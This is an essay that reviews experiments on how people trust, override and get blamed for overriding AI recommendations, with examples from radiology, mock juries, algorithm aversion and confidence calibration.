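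At the start, people in this group thought that the AI was right about 65% of the time when it reported 50% confidence. According to the fitted rates, one error at that confidence level would have lowered their estimate to 58%, and one success would have raised it to 67%. Errors affected this group's baseline trust more than successes did (learning rates of 0.46 and 0.29), while successes had the larger effect in the underconfident group (0.51 against 0.14). Li and Steyvers conclude that people learn most from whatever is most informative, such as a mistake by an AI that reports high confidence. The result is hard to reconcile with a fixed tendency to dwell on an AI's errors. We can learn little from it about confirmation, because participants had no sound basis for an answer of their own to defend.

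Some people failed to adapt. In the reversed group, 44% of participants were right in no more than 60% of the last 20 rounds, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups. Inattention in a nine-minute online task could explain the 15%, but the reversed scale probably explains most of the difference. The people who adapted ended with a *w* of −2.15, so they treated high confidence as a warning, while those who did not adapt ended with a *w* very close to zero. When the AI was wrong, the learning rate for *w* was 0.50 among people who adapted and 0.015 among those who did not.

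A *w* of zero suggests that the second group gave up their initial belief that confidence signals accuracy and did not replace it, although Li and Steyvers say that the group could not overcome this belief. The difference in learning rates does not explain why the group learned poorly. The researchers sorted people by how well they had learned and then fitted a learning model to the same decisions, so the slow learners were almost bound to have low rates.

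An overseer could apply the same kind of learning to her overrides. If she wrongly overrides a recommendation that the AI gave with 95% confidence, she has reason to trust it more when it is that confident, but little reason to change how she treats its low-confidence recommendations. The experiment doesn't show how well people would do this while also forming their own judgments. Most overseers also have far fewer marked cases to learn from than the experiment's 50 in nine minutes.

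### Dismissing advice without learning the result

An overseer can apply the formula only once she knows the result, but if she is 95% sure of her own answer, she might count the AI's disagreement as an error right away and trust it less on the next case. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* tests this possibility. The 377 participants looked at 160 photographs of faces. For each one, they estimated the probability that the person was over 21, saw whether an AI rated the person as more likely to be over or under 21, and could then revise their estimate, without ever learning the person's age.

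The researchers counted a dismissal when a participant was at least 90% sure, the AI contradicted her, and she moved her estimate by no more than five percentage points. They included only participants who had already revised an estimate at least once, to exclude people who had never responded to the AI. This left 3,122 dismissals by 264 people. After a dismissal, participants revised their estimate on the next face 10.7% of the time, compared with 22.0% at other times.

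People appeared half as willing to listen to the AI after dismissing it once, but the same pattern could appear even if dismissals had no effect. Suppose two participants each judge 160 faces, and dismissing the AI never affects their later revisions. The first revises 40% of her estimates and dismisses the AI five times, while the second revises 5% of his and dismisses it 25 times. Of the 30 faces that follow a dismissal, 25 belong to the second participant, so together they revise about 11% of those estimates, compared with about 24% of the others. The gap arises only because the participant who dismisses the AI more often also revises his estimates less often.

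Researchers can remove this effect by comparing each participant with her own average, a method known as participant fixed effects. When *Learning from an Unknown DGP* did this and also adjusted for the round, the AI's next recommendation and how sure the participant was about the next face, the gap shrank from 11.3 percentage points to 0.7, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.184). Participants still moved less towards the AI's next recommendation, by 0.7 points on a 100-point scale (p = 0.021), but this was one of three measures in an unplanned analysis.

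The control separates two explanations that call for different responses. If dismissing a recommendation makes people less likely to follow later ones, an organisation could try to intervene after each dismissal, perhaps by showing the overseer whether she was right. If some people follow the AI less than others regardless of earlier dismissals, the timing of that intervention would be arbitrary, and the organisation would do better to find out why those people disagree with the AI so often and whether they are right to.

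The near-zero result also fits Jones's experiments, where resisting false arguments without getting feedback did not make people noticeably less willing to follow the assistant later.

### Recovering from a visible mistake

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, summarises their 2015 experiments, in which people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes avoided it even when they had also seen it make fewer mistakes than a human. They tolerated the human's larger errors better than the algorithm's smaller ones. This became known as algorithm aversion.

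People who expect an algorithm to be perfect will lose more trust after its first error, but if they learn equally from every result, they will still end up trusting the more accurate adviser more. High expectations therefore cannot fully explain a lasting aversion to algorithms. Lasting aversion also requires that people either give more weight to an algorithm's errors than to a person's or stop consulting the algorithm before its later results can restore their trust.

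Being able to override a model seems to make people more willing to use it. In the later work by Dietvorst and colleagues, 288 people predicted how high school students had ranked on a maths test, and were paid for accuracy. They knew that a statistical model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Only 32% chose to use the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, compared with 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles. Their adjustments averaged less than half the amount allowed. In another experiment in the series, people who could adjust the forecasts did not lose confidence in the model after it erred. If a company forbids its staff to override a system because their overrides are usually wrong, they might therefore avoid the system altogether, if they have that choice.

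Leffrang, Bösch and Müller, in *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?*, tracked how people used advice over ten decisions. Participants managed flood defences and predicted a river's level to decide how high to stack sandbags. After making a forecast, each saw one from an algorithm or from a human expert, revised their own, and then learned the true level. The algorithm and the expert gave identical forecasts. The first was so far off that following it would have cost participants 30% of their starting money, but the other nine were good.

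Reliance here means how far people moved towards the advice, from 0 if they ignored it to 1 if they adopted it completely. After the bad forecast, reliance on the algorithm did not fall further than reliance on the expert. Between the second decision and the tenth, reliance on the algorithm rose by about 0.28 more than reliance on the expert, or 0.32 after adjusting for what people had expected at the start. That difference is large, given that average reliance across the experiment was 0.36.

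The 0.28 estimate is also uncertain. Only 87 people remained in the analysis, and the margin of error runs from slightly below zero to almost 0.6. The comparison immediately after the bad forecast is just as imprecise, so the experiment could have missed a substantial aversion to the algorithm. Leffrang and colleagues also had no group that received good advice from the beginning. Nine good forecasts might have made people rely more on the algorithm even if they had never seen a bad one.

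The order of an AI's successes and failures should affect trust if recent results matter most, as they do with a fixed learning rate. If someone's trust starts at 50% and her learning rate is 0.3, an AI that is wrong five times, then right, wrong and right would leave her trust at 48%. The same results in reverse order would leave it at 10%. The order would hardly matter at a learning rate of 0.05, where her trust would end at 43% in the original order and 41% in reverse.

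Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025), in *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, showed 24 rows of eight successes and failures to each of the 810 participants in their analysis. For each row, participants decided whether to count on the next outcome being a success. Some believed the rows came from an AI predicting share prices, some from a human doing the same, and others from dice rolls.

Participants were 56 percentage points more likely to count on the AI after a mostly successful series of outcomes than after a mostly unsuccessful one, compared with 61 points for humans and 30 for dice. Whether an AI's or a human's successes came early or late made almost no difference on average. People expected a run to end only with dice, where they were about 14 points less likely to bet on success when the successes were recent.

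This fits a low learning rate or simple counting better than a rate of 0.3. An average near zero could also result if some people expected the AI's streaks to continue and others expected them to end. And participants saw all eight outcomes at once, whereas an overseer sees them one at a time and may have forgotten the early ones.

Herold and colleagues arranged the outcomes so that typical choices did well for half of the participants and badly for the other half, then told participants how many of their own bets had been right. Everyone could then choose an AI or a human as the source of one last row. Among those who had been betting on an AI, 65% stayed with it after good results and 47% after bad ones. Among those who had been betting on humans, 25% stayed with a human after good results and 12% after bad ones. Both groups were more likely to leave their source after bad results, and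 the size of this effect did not differ significantly between them.

### Assistants that adapt to a user's trust

A change of a few points in trust matters here only if it changes how much people rely on the AI. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, asked laypeople to answer science questions and doctors to diagnose fictitious patients, 30 cases each. In each case, participants answered, saw a simulated AI's recommendation, answered again, learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Participants with higher trust were more likely to adopt the AI's answer the next time it contradicted theirs. When doctors' trust was low, they overrode 68% of the AI's correct diagnoses, compared with 40% at other times. When their trust was high, they accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when their trust was lower.

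The gap between low trust (below 5 out of 10) and high trust (above 8) is much larger than the change Yang's participants reported after one override. If the two scales are roughly comparable, someone would need many overrides with the same result to move from one group to the other. The correlation also pools everyone's decisions and, unlike the study of faces, doesn't use fixed effects to control for differences between people. If some people trust AI more and follow it more throughout, a change in one person's trust might affect their decisions less than these figures suggest.

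Srinivasan and Thomason tested an assistant meant to counteract extremes of trust. It added an explanation supporting its recommendation when a user's trust was low, and reasons the recommendation might be wrong when trust was high. Compared with an assistant that never adapted, the supporting explanations reduced wrong overrides by 13% to 31% when trust was low, and the counter-arguments reduced missed overrides by 10% to 23% when trust was high. Showing the same explanations in every case helped less and sometimes did harm.

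A later experiment used a real language model, Llama 3.1, instead of the simulated AI, with 60 people answering science questions. Users with low trust overrode 44% of its correct answers with the adaptive version, compared with 65% without it. Users with high trust accepted 42% of its wrong answers with the adaptive version, compared with 56% without it.

A ten-second pause before the final decision also reduced mistakes when trust was high. A message saying that the AI was thinking did not help when trust was low. The message was also false, because the simulated AI did no extra processing, and an overseer who discovered this would have good reason to trust the system less.

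The comparisons at low and high trust are weaker evidence than the results across all disagreements. Srinivasan and Thomason randomly assigned people to the assistants, but trust changed during the session, partly in response to the assistant. The people whose trust was low with one version may therefore have differed from those whose trust was low with another. The results across all disagreements don't have this problem, and most also favoured the adaptive versions, though by less.

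Almost nobody in these experiments had good reason to trust the simulated AI at 9 out of 10. Its better-calibrated form was right 71% of the time, while the doctors were right 74% of the time on their own and the laypeople 67%. But high trust can be justified when a system is right far more often than its user, and the same counter-arguments could then lead people to abandon correct answers. Srinivasan and Thomason acknowledge this and suggest that assistants should respond to the gap between a user's trust and the AI's reliability.

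Such an assistant would also need an estimate of how much the user trusts it. In the experiments, people reported their trust after every case, which few would tolerate at work. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer it from the history of each session instead. The running-average formula, with a single learning rate for everyone, produced estimates that had a correlation of only 0.43 with the trust that new users reported. A statistical model trained on earlier sessions reached 0.51. People start from different levels of trust and may learn at different rates, as Li and Steyvers found, so one rate was unlikely to fit them all. None of the methods reliably identified when trust was very low or very high, so an assistant that relied on them would often present arguments against its own recommendation to a user who already doubted it.

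## How do other people judge an override once the outcome is known?

How often an overseer follows an AI depends on her trust in it and on how she expects patients, managers or a court to judge her if a case goes wrong. If they would blame her more for wrongly overriding the AI than for following its wrong advice, she has a reason to accept advice she doubts.

Suppose a radiologist reads a brain scan for a doctor who wants to give a patient a clot-dissolving drug. The drug could save the patient, but it is dangerous if the brain is already bleeding. The AI reports bleeding. The radiologist studies the scan, takes the alert into account and puts the chance of bleeding at 2%, low enough that treatment is the better choice. She overrides the AI, but the patient's brain turns out to be bleeding.

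Hindsight bias would make a reviewer think the chance of bleeding had looked more like 30%. It also distorts people's memory of their own forecasts. Outcome bias would make a reviewer think worse of her decision even while accepting that the chance was 2%. A written estimate from the time could correct the hindsight bias but not the outcome bias, because a reviewer with outcome bias already accepts the 2% figure.

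### Judging a decision by its result

In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) told people the odds that the decision-maker had faced, in order to isolate outcome bias. Their experiments involved no AI. In the first, 20 students evaluated 15 medical decisions. In one, a physician goes ahead with a bypass operation that would relieve a man's pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but kills 8% of patients. On a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct), the students gave this decision an average of 0.85 if the man survived and −0.05 if he died.

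Each student saw both versions, and many said they remembered their earlier rating and repeated it, which probably made the gap smaller. Seven of the eight students Baron and Hershey asked said that outcomes should not affect such ratings, but those seven showed the bias too.

*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the bypass case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. The gap was larger this time, with the physician's decision rated 1.81 on average after a success and 0.45 after a death. When the patient had made the decision, the ratings were 1.76 and 0.90, so people judged the physician more harshly than the patient after a death. Only 44 participants said that outcomes should not count, and they also rated successful decisions higher (1.71 against 0.96).

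Judging a decision partly by its outcome is sometimes reasonable. Baron and Hershey point out that a bad result is some evidence of a bad decision if the reviewer doesn't know what the decision-maker knew, as is often the case when a hospital investigates an override. But the experiments show that outcomes influence people's judgments even when they have all the relevant information.

Another experiment in the 1988 series more closely resembles an override, because participants also learned what the rejected option would have produced. In the scenario, a man turns down an 80% chance of $300 and takes a certain $200. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated his choice at 15.1 if the gamble would have paid nothing and 9.3 if it would have paid $300, although he received $200 in both cases.

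Baron and Hershey thought this comparison was impossible in medicine because people usually don't know how the rejected option would have turned out. An AI's recommendation partly changes that. Once the bleeding is obvious, a reviewer can easily imagine the radiologist accepting the alert and the patient avoiding the drug. Without the AI, the reviewer would have to imagine her noticing a bleed she had missed. We might therefore expect people to blame her more for overriding a correct alert than for missing the same bleed when she had no AI.

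### Mock jurors and a cancer drug

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) examines how potential jurors judge a physician who followed or rejected AI advice. The researchers analysed answers from 1,356 American adults, after excluding about a third of those who finished, mostly for failing comprehension checks. Each participant read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose hospital routinely used an AI to recommend drug doses. The AI recommended either the standard dose or one five times as high, and the physician accepted or rejected its advice. The treatment always harmed the patient. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made that decision.

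Tobia and colleagues treat the accepted advice as wrong and the rejected advice as right, so their experiment compares failing to override bad advice with overriding good advice. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues later repeated the experiment with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians (*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, 2026). German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, so physicians' opinions matter more there than those of potential jurors.

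The table rearranges the published averages to compare physicians who gave the same kind of dose. (The paper prints one of the physicians' averages as 60.07, evidently a misprint for 6.07.)

| Who judged | Dose the physician gave | AI had recommended it | AI had recommended the other dose | Cost of overriding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2020 | Standard | 5.77 | 4.55 | 1.22 |
| US adults, 2020 | Unusual | 5.09 | 3.87 | 1.22 |
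| US adults, 2023 | Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 | 0.42 |
| US adults, 2023 | Unusual | 5.16 | 4.74 | 0.42 |
| German physicians, 2023–24 | Standard | 6.03 | 5.79 | 0.24 |
| German physicians, 2023–24 | Unusual | 6.07 | 5.31 | 0.76 |
| German adults, 2023 | Standard | 5.24 | 4.94 | 0.30 |
| German adults, 2023 | Unusual | 4.80 | 4.73 | 0.07 |

In 2020, the physician lost 1.22 points for overriding the AI, whichever dose she gave, and 0.68 points for giving an unusual dose, whether or not the AI had suggested it. If she rejected a standard recommendation, she lost both amounts, or 1.90 points. If she rejected an unusual one, she lost 1.22 points for overriding but avoided the 0.68-point loss by returning to standard care, so she ended up only 0.54 points worse off than if she had accepted it. Giving the standard dose therefore reduced the penalty for overriding the AI, but she still did better by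 accepting its recommendation.

The penalty for overriding was a third as large among Americans in 2023. Attitudes may have changed, but the procedure could also explain the difference, because the later participants imagined serving on a jury in a lawsuit and answered a differently worded question. Among the German physicians, the penalty looks larger for unusual doses than for standard ones, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

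Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that people judged accepting and rejecting unusual advice as equally reasonable. But their test counts two averages as equivalent if they differ by less than half a standard deviation, about 0.8 points in the American sample. The penalty for overriding in that sample was only 0.42 points, so the test could miss a difference that matters.

These ratings may not match the verdicts of real juries. Even the worst average, 3.87, is close to the middle of the scale, and real jurors hear from experts on both sides and argue with one another. The physician in the story also harms her patient every time. As Tobia and colleagues note, a physician's risk of losing a lawsuit depends on how likely harm is, so one who is confident that the AI is wrong can reduce that risk by overriding it.

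### Missing what the AI found

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues with more than 1,300 participants. Participants considered a radiologist more culpable for missing an abnormality if an AI had detected it. Bernstein warns that a radiologist who dismisses an AI's correct finding could be legally worse off than if she had missed the abnormality without AI.

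Some extra blame is reasonable, because an alert gives the radiologist information. Suppose 50 of 1,000 scans show bleeding, and the AI flags 45 of them plus 95 scans that don't. An alert raises the chance of bleeding from 5% to 32% (45 out of 140), so she should look at the scan again. But about two in three alerts are false, and a juror who hears only about the one that was right may not realise this.

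Telling jurors how often the AI makes mistakes might therefore help. Bernstein's experiment suggested that it can reduce the blame, according to a later paper by the same group, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*. The choice of figure would matter, because the AI in the invented example is right about 90% of all scans, and a lawyer who quoted that number could make the override look reckless. To judge the override, jurors need to know that only 32% of the AI's alerts are right. Even that figure covers all flagged scans, including obvious bleeds that no radiologist would dispute.

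The later paper tested whether blame depends on when a radiologist sees the AI's result. Its 282 participants read about a radiologist who dismissed an AI's correct warning of a brain bleed. The patient received a clot-dissolving drug and suffered irreversible brain damage. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, she read it first without the AI and again with it. Participants sided with the patient 74.7% of the time when she read the scan once and 52.9% when she read it twice. Allowing for chance, the true difference is probably between 11 and 33 percentage points.

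These correspond to AI-first and human-first workflows. Jurors may have blamed the radiologist less in the human-first version because she kept her first answer, as research on regret would suggest, or because they gave her credit for looking twice. Researchers would need a version in which she reads the scan twice after seeing the AI's answer to separate these explanations.

A human-first workflow could also make it look worse when the radiologist correctly reports a bleed, then changes her mind because the AI finds nothing, since her first reading proves that she had seen it. AJMC (2026) notes that nobody yet knows whether reading twice reduces blame when the AI misses an abnormality.

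People may distrust an override before they know how it turned out. In *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies*, about 1,600 participants imagined receiving the result of a lung scan read by a radiologist. When no AI was involved, 63% chose to follow her recommendation. Only 47.9% did when she was less worried about the scan than the AI and recommended doing less. When she was more worried than the AI, 64.5% followed her recommendation, about the same as with no AI.

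### When following the AI is the custom

Jurors' reactions could change as AI advice becomes routine. Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025), in *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, tested how custom affects people's judgment of mistakes. In one experiment, 594 people read about a college that had used either a human admissions officer or an algorithm for ten years. About 85% of other colleges used and depended on the same method. They then learned that either an officer or an algorithm had failed a test by missing 16 of 30 applicants who later didn't graduate. Another 605 people read a similar story in which 12 of 30 faulty loudspeakers were missed.

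Participants rated how serious the error was and how much it concerned them, and the researchers combined the two ratings into a score from 1 to 6. Participants also chose between humans and algorithms for the next five years.

| Task and customary method | Severity of human's error | Severity of algorithm's error | Still chose humans after a human's error | Still chose algorithms after an algorithm's error |
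|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions, human | 4.23 | 5.01 | 55% | 11% |
| Admissions, algorithm | 4.60 | 4.91 | 18% | 19% |
| Loudspeakers, human | 4.68 | 5.36 | 48% | 6% |
| Loudspeakers, algorithm | 4.93 | 5.16 | 7% | 31% |

People judged the algorithm's errors more harshly in every comparison, but the gap shrank by more than half when using the algorithm was customary. The human's errors seemed slightly worse in that case, by 0.37 points for admissions and 0.25 for loudspeakers. Custom had a much larger effect on what people wanted to do next.

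Nobody in these stories received advice, so any lesson for overrides is an inference. If accepting the AI's advice becomes normal, only wrong overrides will depart from custom, so we should expect people to become somewhat harsher about them and more forgiving of missed overrides. The last two columns also suggest that after a wrong override in a workplace where everyone normally follows the AI, managers may be less interested in blaming the overseer than in letting the AI decide alone.

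That second inference needs some caution because participants had to choose between a method that had just failed a test and one whose results they had not seen. They may also have reasonably assumed that a method most colleges used worked well and would be expensive to replace.

Tobia and colleagues likewise predict that the legal incentive to accept AI advice will grow as more physicians use it, because people's idea of what is reasonable depends partly on what they think is common. The smaller penalty in the 2023 American sample doesn't support this prediction, but the study is not a good test of it because both versions of the story described the AI as routine. Neither version shows how jurors would treat a physician who overrode a system that few hospitals had adopted.

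The outcome can also change what people think is common practice. In the bypass experiment, Aiyer and colleagues asked whether most people would have gone ahead with the operation. The average answer was 4.04 out of 5 after a success and 3.78 after a death. If jurors judge an override by asking what most physicians would have done, outcome bias may affect their answer.

### Accepting advice to avoid blame

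Let *p* be the overseer's estimate of the chance that the AI is wrong in a particular case. If she accepts its advice, she risks blame for a missed override with probability *p*. If she rejects it, she risks blame for a wrong override with probability 1 − *p*. Call the amounts of blame *M* and *W*. Overriding exposes her to less expected blame only if

*p* > *W*/(*W* + *M*)

If a person would be blamed equally for wrongly overriding an AI and for wrongly following it, she can minimize her expected blame by overriding whenever she thinks the AI is more likely wrong than right. If a wrong override brings twice as much blame, she needs to be more than 67% sure that the AI is wrong, and if it brings three times as much, more than 75%.

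In the alternative version of the invented example, 14 of the overseer's 20 overrides were right, and the pair got 88 cases out of 100 right. At three units of blame for a wrong override and one for a missed override, she received 18 units for her 6 wrong overrides. If she had accepted all 20 recommendations, she would have received 14 units for 14 missed overrides. Accepting them would have reduced her blame but lowered accuracy to the AI's own 80%. The real ratio of blame can't be calculated from the mock-jury ratings, because a point on a scale of reasonableness is not a fixed amount of blame.

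Sometimes she will protect herself by overriding the AI instead. The lung-scan participants didn't penalise the radiologist for being more worried than the AI. A radiologist who mainly fears complaints would therefore accept alerts she doubts but override "normal" tags when she has the slightest suspicion. Her overall acceptance rate might not change, so an organisation that looked only at that rate would miss both habits.

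Some radiologists believe that fear of blame already has this effect. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* quotes Grayson Baird, one of Bernstein's co-authors: "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." *Radiologist burnout* cites a survey of breast-imaging specialists in which fear of lawsuits affected more than 52% of respondents. But the survey was about stress in general and Baird was describing an incentive, so neither shows that radiologists accept alerts they think are false.

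The German screening data suggest that any pressure to accept AI alerts out of fear of blame has limits. Radiologists there rejected just over half of the alerts, even though some of the women whose alerts they rejected might later turn out to have cancer. They might have rejected more if they had felt safer, so the figure can't rule out that they accepted some alerts to protect themselves.

Defensive acceptance means following advice without believing it, so it would be most common among people who distrust the AI. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, only 2 of 65 radiologists said they trusted the AI when it conflicted with their first impression, while 33 said they trusted it when it agreed with them. These answers don't show that the radiologists override the AI freely, because the survey measured their trust and not what they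 wrote in their reports.

There is also a legal argument for the reverse, defensive overriding. AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* quotes authors who think the safest way for physicians to use AI is to confirm what they would have done anyway, because the law protects those who follow standard care. A physician who believed this would reject an unusual recommendation even if she thought it was right. She has little reason to do so based on the mock-jury experiments, since the 2020 participants preferred acceptance and none of the three later groups clearly preferred rejection. But she would decide based on what she thinks jurors want, and she may never have heard of these experiments.

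To detect defensive acceptance directly, researchers would need to know what overseers privately believe. They could ask radiologists to read scans, see the AI's answer, state their confidence in it anonymously and then sign a report. Half of the radiologists would expect a reviewer to see only their wrong overrides, and the other half would expect the reviewer to see all their mistakes, including wrong answers they accepted from the AI. If the first group accepted the AI's answer more often at the same level of private confidence, fear of blame would be the likely reason.

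## Does a logged track record correct memory and trust?

In an override log, an overseer records the AI's recommendation, her own choice and her reason at the time of each decision, then adds the outcome once it is known. No published experiment appears to have compared overseers who can consult such a log with overseers who have to remember their overrides. The nearest evidence comes from students who wrote down how sure they were during an exam, and from experiments that gave people figures about an AI's accuracy or confidence.

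### What each part of a log can correct

| What the overseer records | Error it can correct | What it leaves uncorrected |
|---|---|---|
| Her answer and confidence, before the outcome | Hindsight bias about her own judgment | Outcome bias |
| Every known result, good or bad | Selective recall | Results that nobody learns |
| The right answer in disputed cases | Missing feedback | Chance, if there are few disputes |

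A note made at the time of the decision can correct an overseer's memory of how sure she was, but not her feeling that the outcome was inevitable. It also won't stop a manager with outcome bias from judging her decision by its result.

A complete count corrects selective recall, though the box game suggests the correction may be small. The count would matter more to someone who dwells on her wrong overrides, or to a doctor who remembers the AI's diagnoses as her own and thinks she rarely follows the AI.

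Neither record helps if nobody learns the right answer. The lender whose AI recommended granting every loan could log all 20 of her refusals and still not know whether any of those applicants would have repaid. To find out, her bank would have to lend to some of the applicants she wanted to refuse. A hospital has cheaper options, such as asking another radiologist to reread disputed scans, although a second opinion doesn't prove what was wrong with the patient.

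### Confidence written down during an exam

The best evidence for recording confidence comes from research on exams, not AI. In the first of two studies in *The instinct fallacy* (Couchman, Miller and colleagues, 2016), undergraduates taking a real multiple-choice exam marked each answer as known or as a guess, and noted whether they had changed it. As in earlier research, their changes led to a right answer more often than a wrong one. But the marks also showed which answers students should have left alone. Richmond explains in *The First Instinct Fallacy* that the answers students kept tended to be right if marked as known and wrong if marked as guesses.

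In the second study, students rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The answers they kept were right more often than not, and the ratings again predicted which ones were right. Always changing answers and never changing them would therefore both have been bad rules.

The students' impressions after the exam were much less accurate than their notes, and they judged their overall performance poorly. In PsyPost's *Should you rely on first instincts when answering a multiple choice exam?* (2015), Couchman writes that the overwhelming majority also thought a first answer was more likely to be right than a changed one, although this was not true on their own exams. An even larger majority said a teacher had told them this, so faulty memory may not have been the main source of the belief.

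Couchman argues that the ratings helped students choose better and so get better results. The studies don't establish this, because he describes no comparison group that took the exam without recording confidence. An unsure student may reconsider an answer whether or not she writes "guess" next to it. An overseer might benefit more than a student from a written rating, because she may learn the outcome weeks later, when she has forgotten how sure she was.

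Suppose the overseer in the invented example had rated her confidence, marking ten of her 20 overrides "sure" and ten "unsure". Six of the sure ones were right, but only two of the unsure ones. Her total of 8 out of 20 suggests that she should stop overriding, but the split suggests that she should still override when she is sure. If she had accepted the recommendation in the unsure cases, she would have gained eight right answers and lost two. The pair would then have got 82 cases right instead of 76, compared with 80 for the AI alone.

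Ten cases of each kind are too few to establish such a rule. A 95% interval around six out of ten runs from about 31% to 83%, and she found the rule by looking for a pattern in results she already had, so she would need to check it against new cases. But she could not have looked for the pattern without the ratings.

### Telling people how accurate the AI is

An organisation could tell its overseers how often the AI is right, so they don't have to keep count themselves. Before 2025, several experiments found that people trusted an AI more when they saw high accuracy figures. In one of them, Ahn and colleagues (2024) found that accuracy information increased trust but had only a modest effect on how well people performed.

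*Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) compared different kinds of accuracy information. The 272 American participants judged whether people in a Californian survey earned more than $80,000 a year, based on details such as age, education and working hours. They did ten practice cases and then 40 that counted towards a bonus. One group worked alone, and the others saw the answers of an AI that was right in 80% of cases.

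| What participants saw | Average score |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| The AI's answer | 79.0% |
| The answer, after learning that the AI is right 80% of the time | 79.6% |
| The answer and the AI's confidence in it | 82.5% |
| The answer, the 80% figure and the AI's accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |

Knowing the AI's overall accuracy made almost no difference to the scores. People followed the AI more, but not more selectively. The odds of following it rose by about a third both when it was right and when it was wrong, although the second estimate is less certain because the AI made only eight mistakes in the main task. We would expect this result because people can't tell from a single accuracy figure which recommendations to doubt.

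The accuracy for similar people comes closest to a track record broken down by type of case. To calculate it, Behzad and colleagues trained a second model to group people by how often the AI was right about them. Participants then saw, for example, that the AI was 82.5% accurate for people like the one they were judging. Compared with participants who saw only the AI's answer, they were less likely to follow wrong advice when this figure was low and more likely to follow it when it was high. The researchers had deliberately chosen half of the AI's mistakes from groups where its record was good. Participants used the figure sensibly, but relying on it led them to accept some of these mistakes.

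The last two groups in the table did significantly better than the people who worked alone, but Behzad and colleagues collected the data on people working alone separately. The gap of about two points between people who knew only the overall accuracy and those who also knew the accuracy for similar people could easily be due to chance. So could the slight signs that knowing the accuracy for similar people made participants more selective than knowing the AI's confidence did.

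This experiment also roughly tests a record against memory. After every case, participants learned whether their own decision had been right. Because there were only two possible answers, this showed them whether the AI had been right too, so those who saw only the AI's answer could have kept their own count of its mistakes. Those who were given the 80% figure didn't need to keep count, and they scored only 0.6 points higher. But the figure wasn't much like a log, because they got it before they started and it included nothing about their own overrides.

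Knowing an AI's track record may not be enough to make people use it well. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants got 37.0% of difficult questions right on their own and 49.8% after seeing the AI's predictions. They knew the AI had previously been right about 76% of the time. If it was as accurate on these questions, they would have scored far higher by always copying it. The reported results cover only people who knew the figure (about 27, judging from the published statistics), so it is unclear whether knowing it affected them at all.

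The accuracy people see in an AI may influence them more than the accuracy they read about. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) summarises older experiments in which this was often the case. In the paper's own study, 418 people in Britain saw 15 AI assessments of skin lesions. Each received one of five introductions, which differed in how much they explained about the AI's performance and limitations, and one of five sets of cases, which differed in how well the AI did. For each case, participants rated their trust in the assessment and estimated its accuracy. They never saw the correct diagnoses.

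Participants' trust did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases. Ventura and colleagues nevertheless conclude that experience with the AI mattered more than the introduction. They measured calibration as the distance between a participant's ratings and the AI's actual performance. For trust in individual assessments, the set of cases explained about 31% of the variation in this distance, and the introduction explained another 3%.

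That comparison probably exaggerates what people learned from experience. If participants ignored the cases and always answered 70 out of 100, they would be 10 points off when the AI was right in 80% of their set and 20 points off when it was right in half. The set of cases would then explain much of the variation in calibration even though it had no effect on their answers. In the trust ratings themselves, the set explained 6.4% of the variation and the introduction another 5.4%, so the two mattered about equally. Participants never learned the diagnoses, so a much larger effect of the AI's actual accuracy would be surprising.

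*The Belief Update Gate* (2026) distinguishes three ways in which evidence about an AI can fail to improve reliance. People may not change their reported belief, may change it too little, or may change it without changing how often they follow the AI. The third occurred among the students whom Jones and colleagues gave no feedback, who rated the bad assistant slightly lower but followed it just as often. Behzad's participants showed the reverse. Accuracy information changed how often they followed the AI, but their trust ratings did not differ significantly between groups.

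*The Belief Update Gate* suggests that researchers try running summaries of performance when single pieces of feedback fail to change people's beliefs. An override log could provide such a summary. Researchers would have to measure both trust and reliance to test whether it works, since a log could easily change one without the other.

### A confidence score is not a track record

Many systems show a confidence score with each recommendation. The score is a forecast about one case, and a system can produce it on its first day of use, whereas a track record is a count of what happened in earlier cases. The two are easy to confuse because both may appear on the screen as "90%".

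In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, presented at a 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues reported what happens when an AI's confidence scores are wrong. Their 184 participants solved 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. For each puzzle, they answered alone, saw a simulated AI's answer and its confidence (high, medium or low), and could then change their own answer. The AI was right in ten puzzles. Its confidence was well calibrated in eight puzzles (high when it was right, low when it was wrong), miscalibrated in seven and medium in five.

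The AI's advice raised participants' accuracy by 20 percentage points when its confidence was well calibrated and by only 2 points when it was miscalibrated. Participants who started with a wrong answer switched to the right one more often than not when the AI gave correct advice with high confidence, but when it gave correct advice with low confidence, they stayed wrong far more often than they switched.

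Fregosi and colleagues suggest that participants may have sensed that the miscalibrated scores were unreliable, because they resisted the advice more and found it slightly less useful. A simpler explanation for the resistance is that participants took the scores at face value. When the AI is right, a miscalibrated score is a low one, so people who believe it will resist the advice. They will also accept wrong advice more often when its score is miscalibrated, as participants did. People who recognized that the scores were unreliable would have avoided that mistake.

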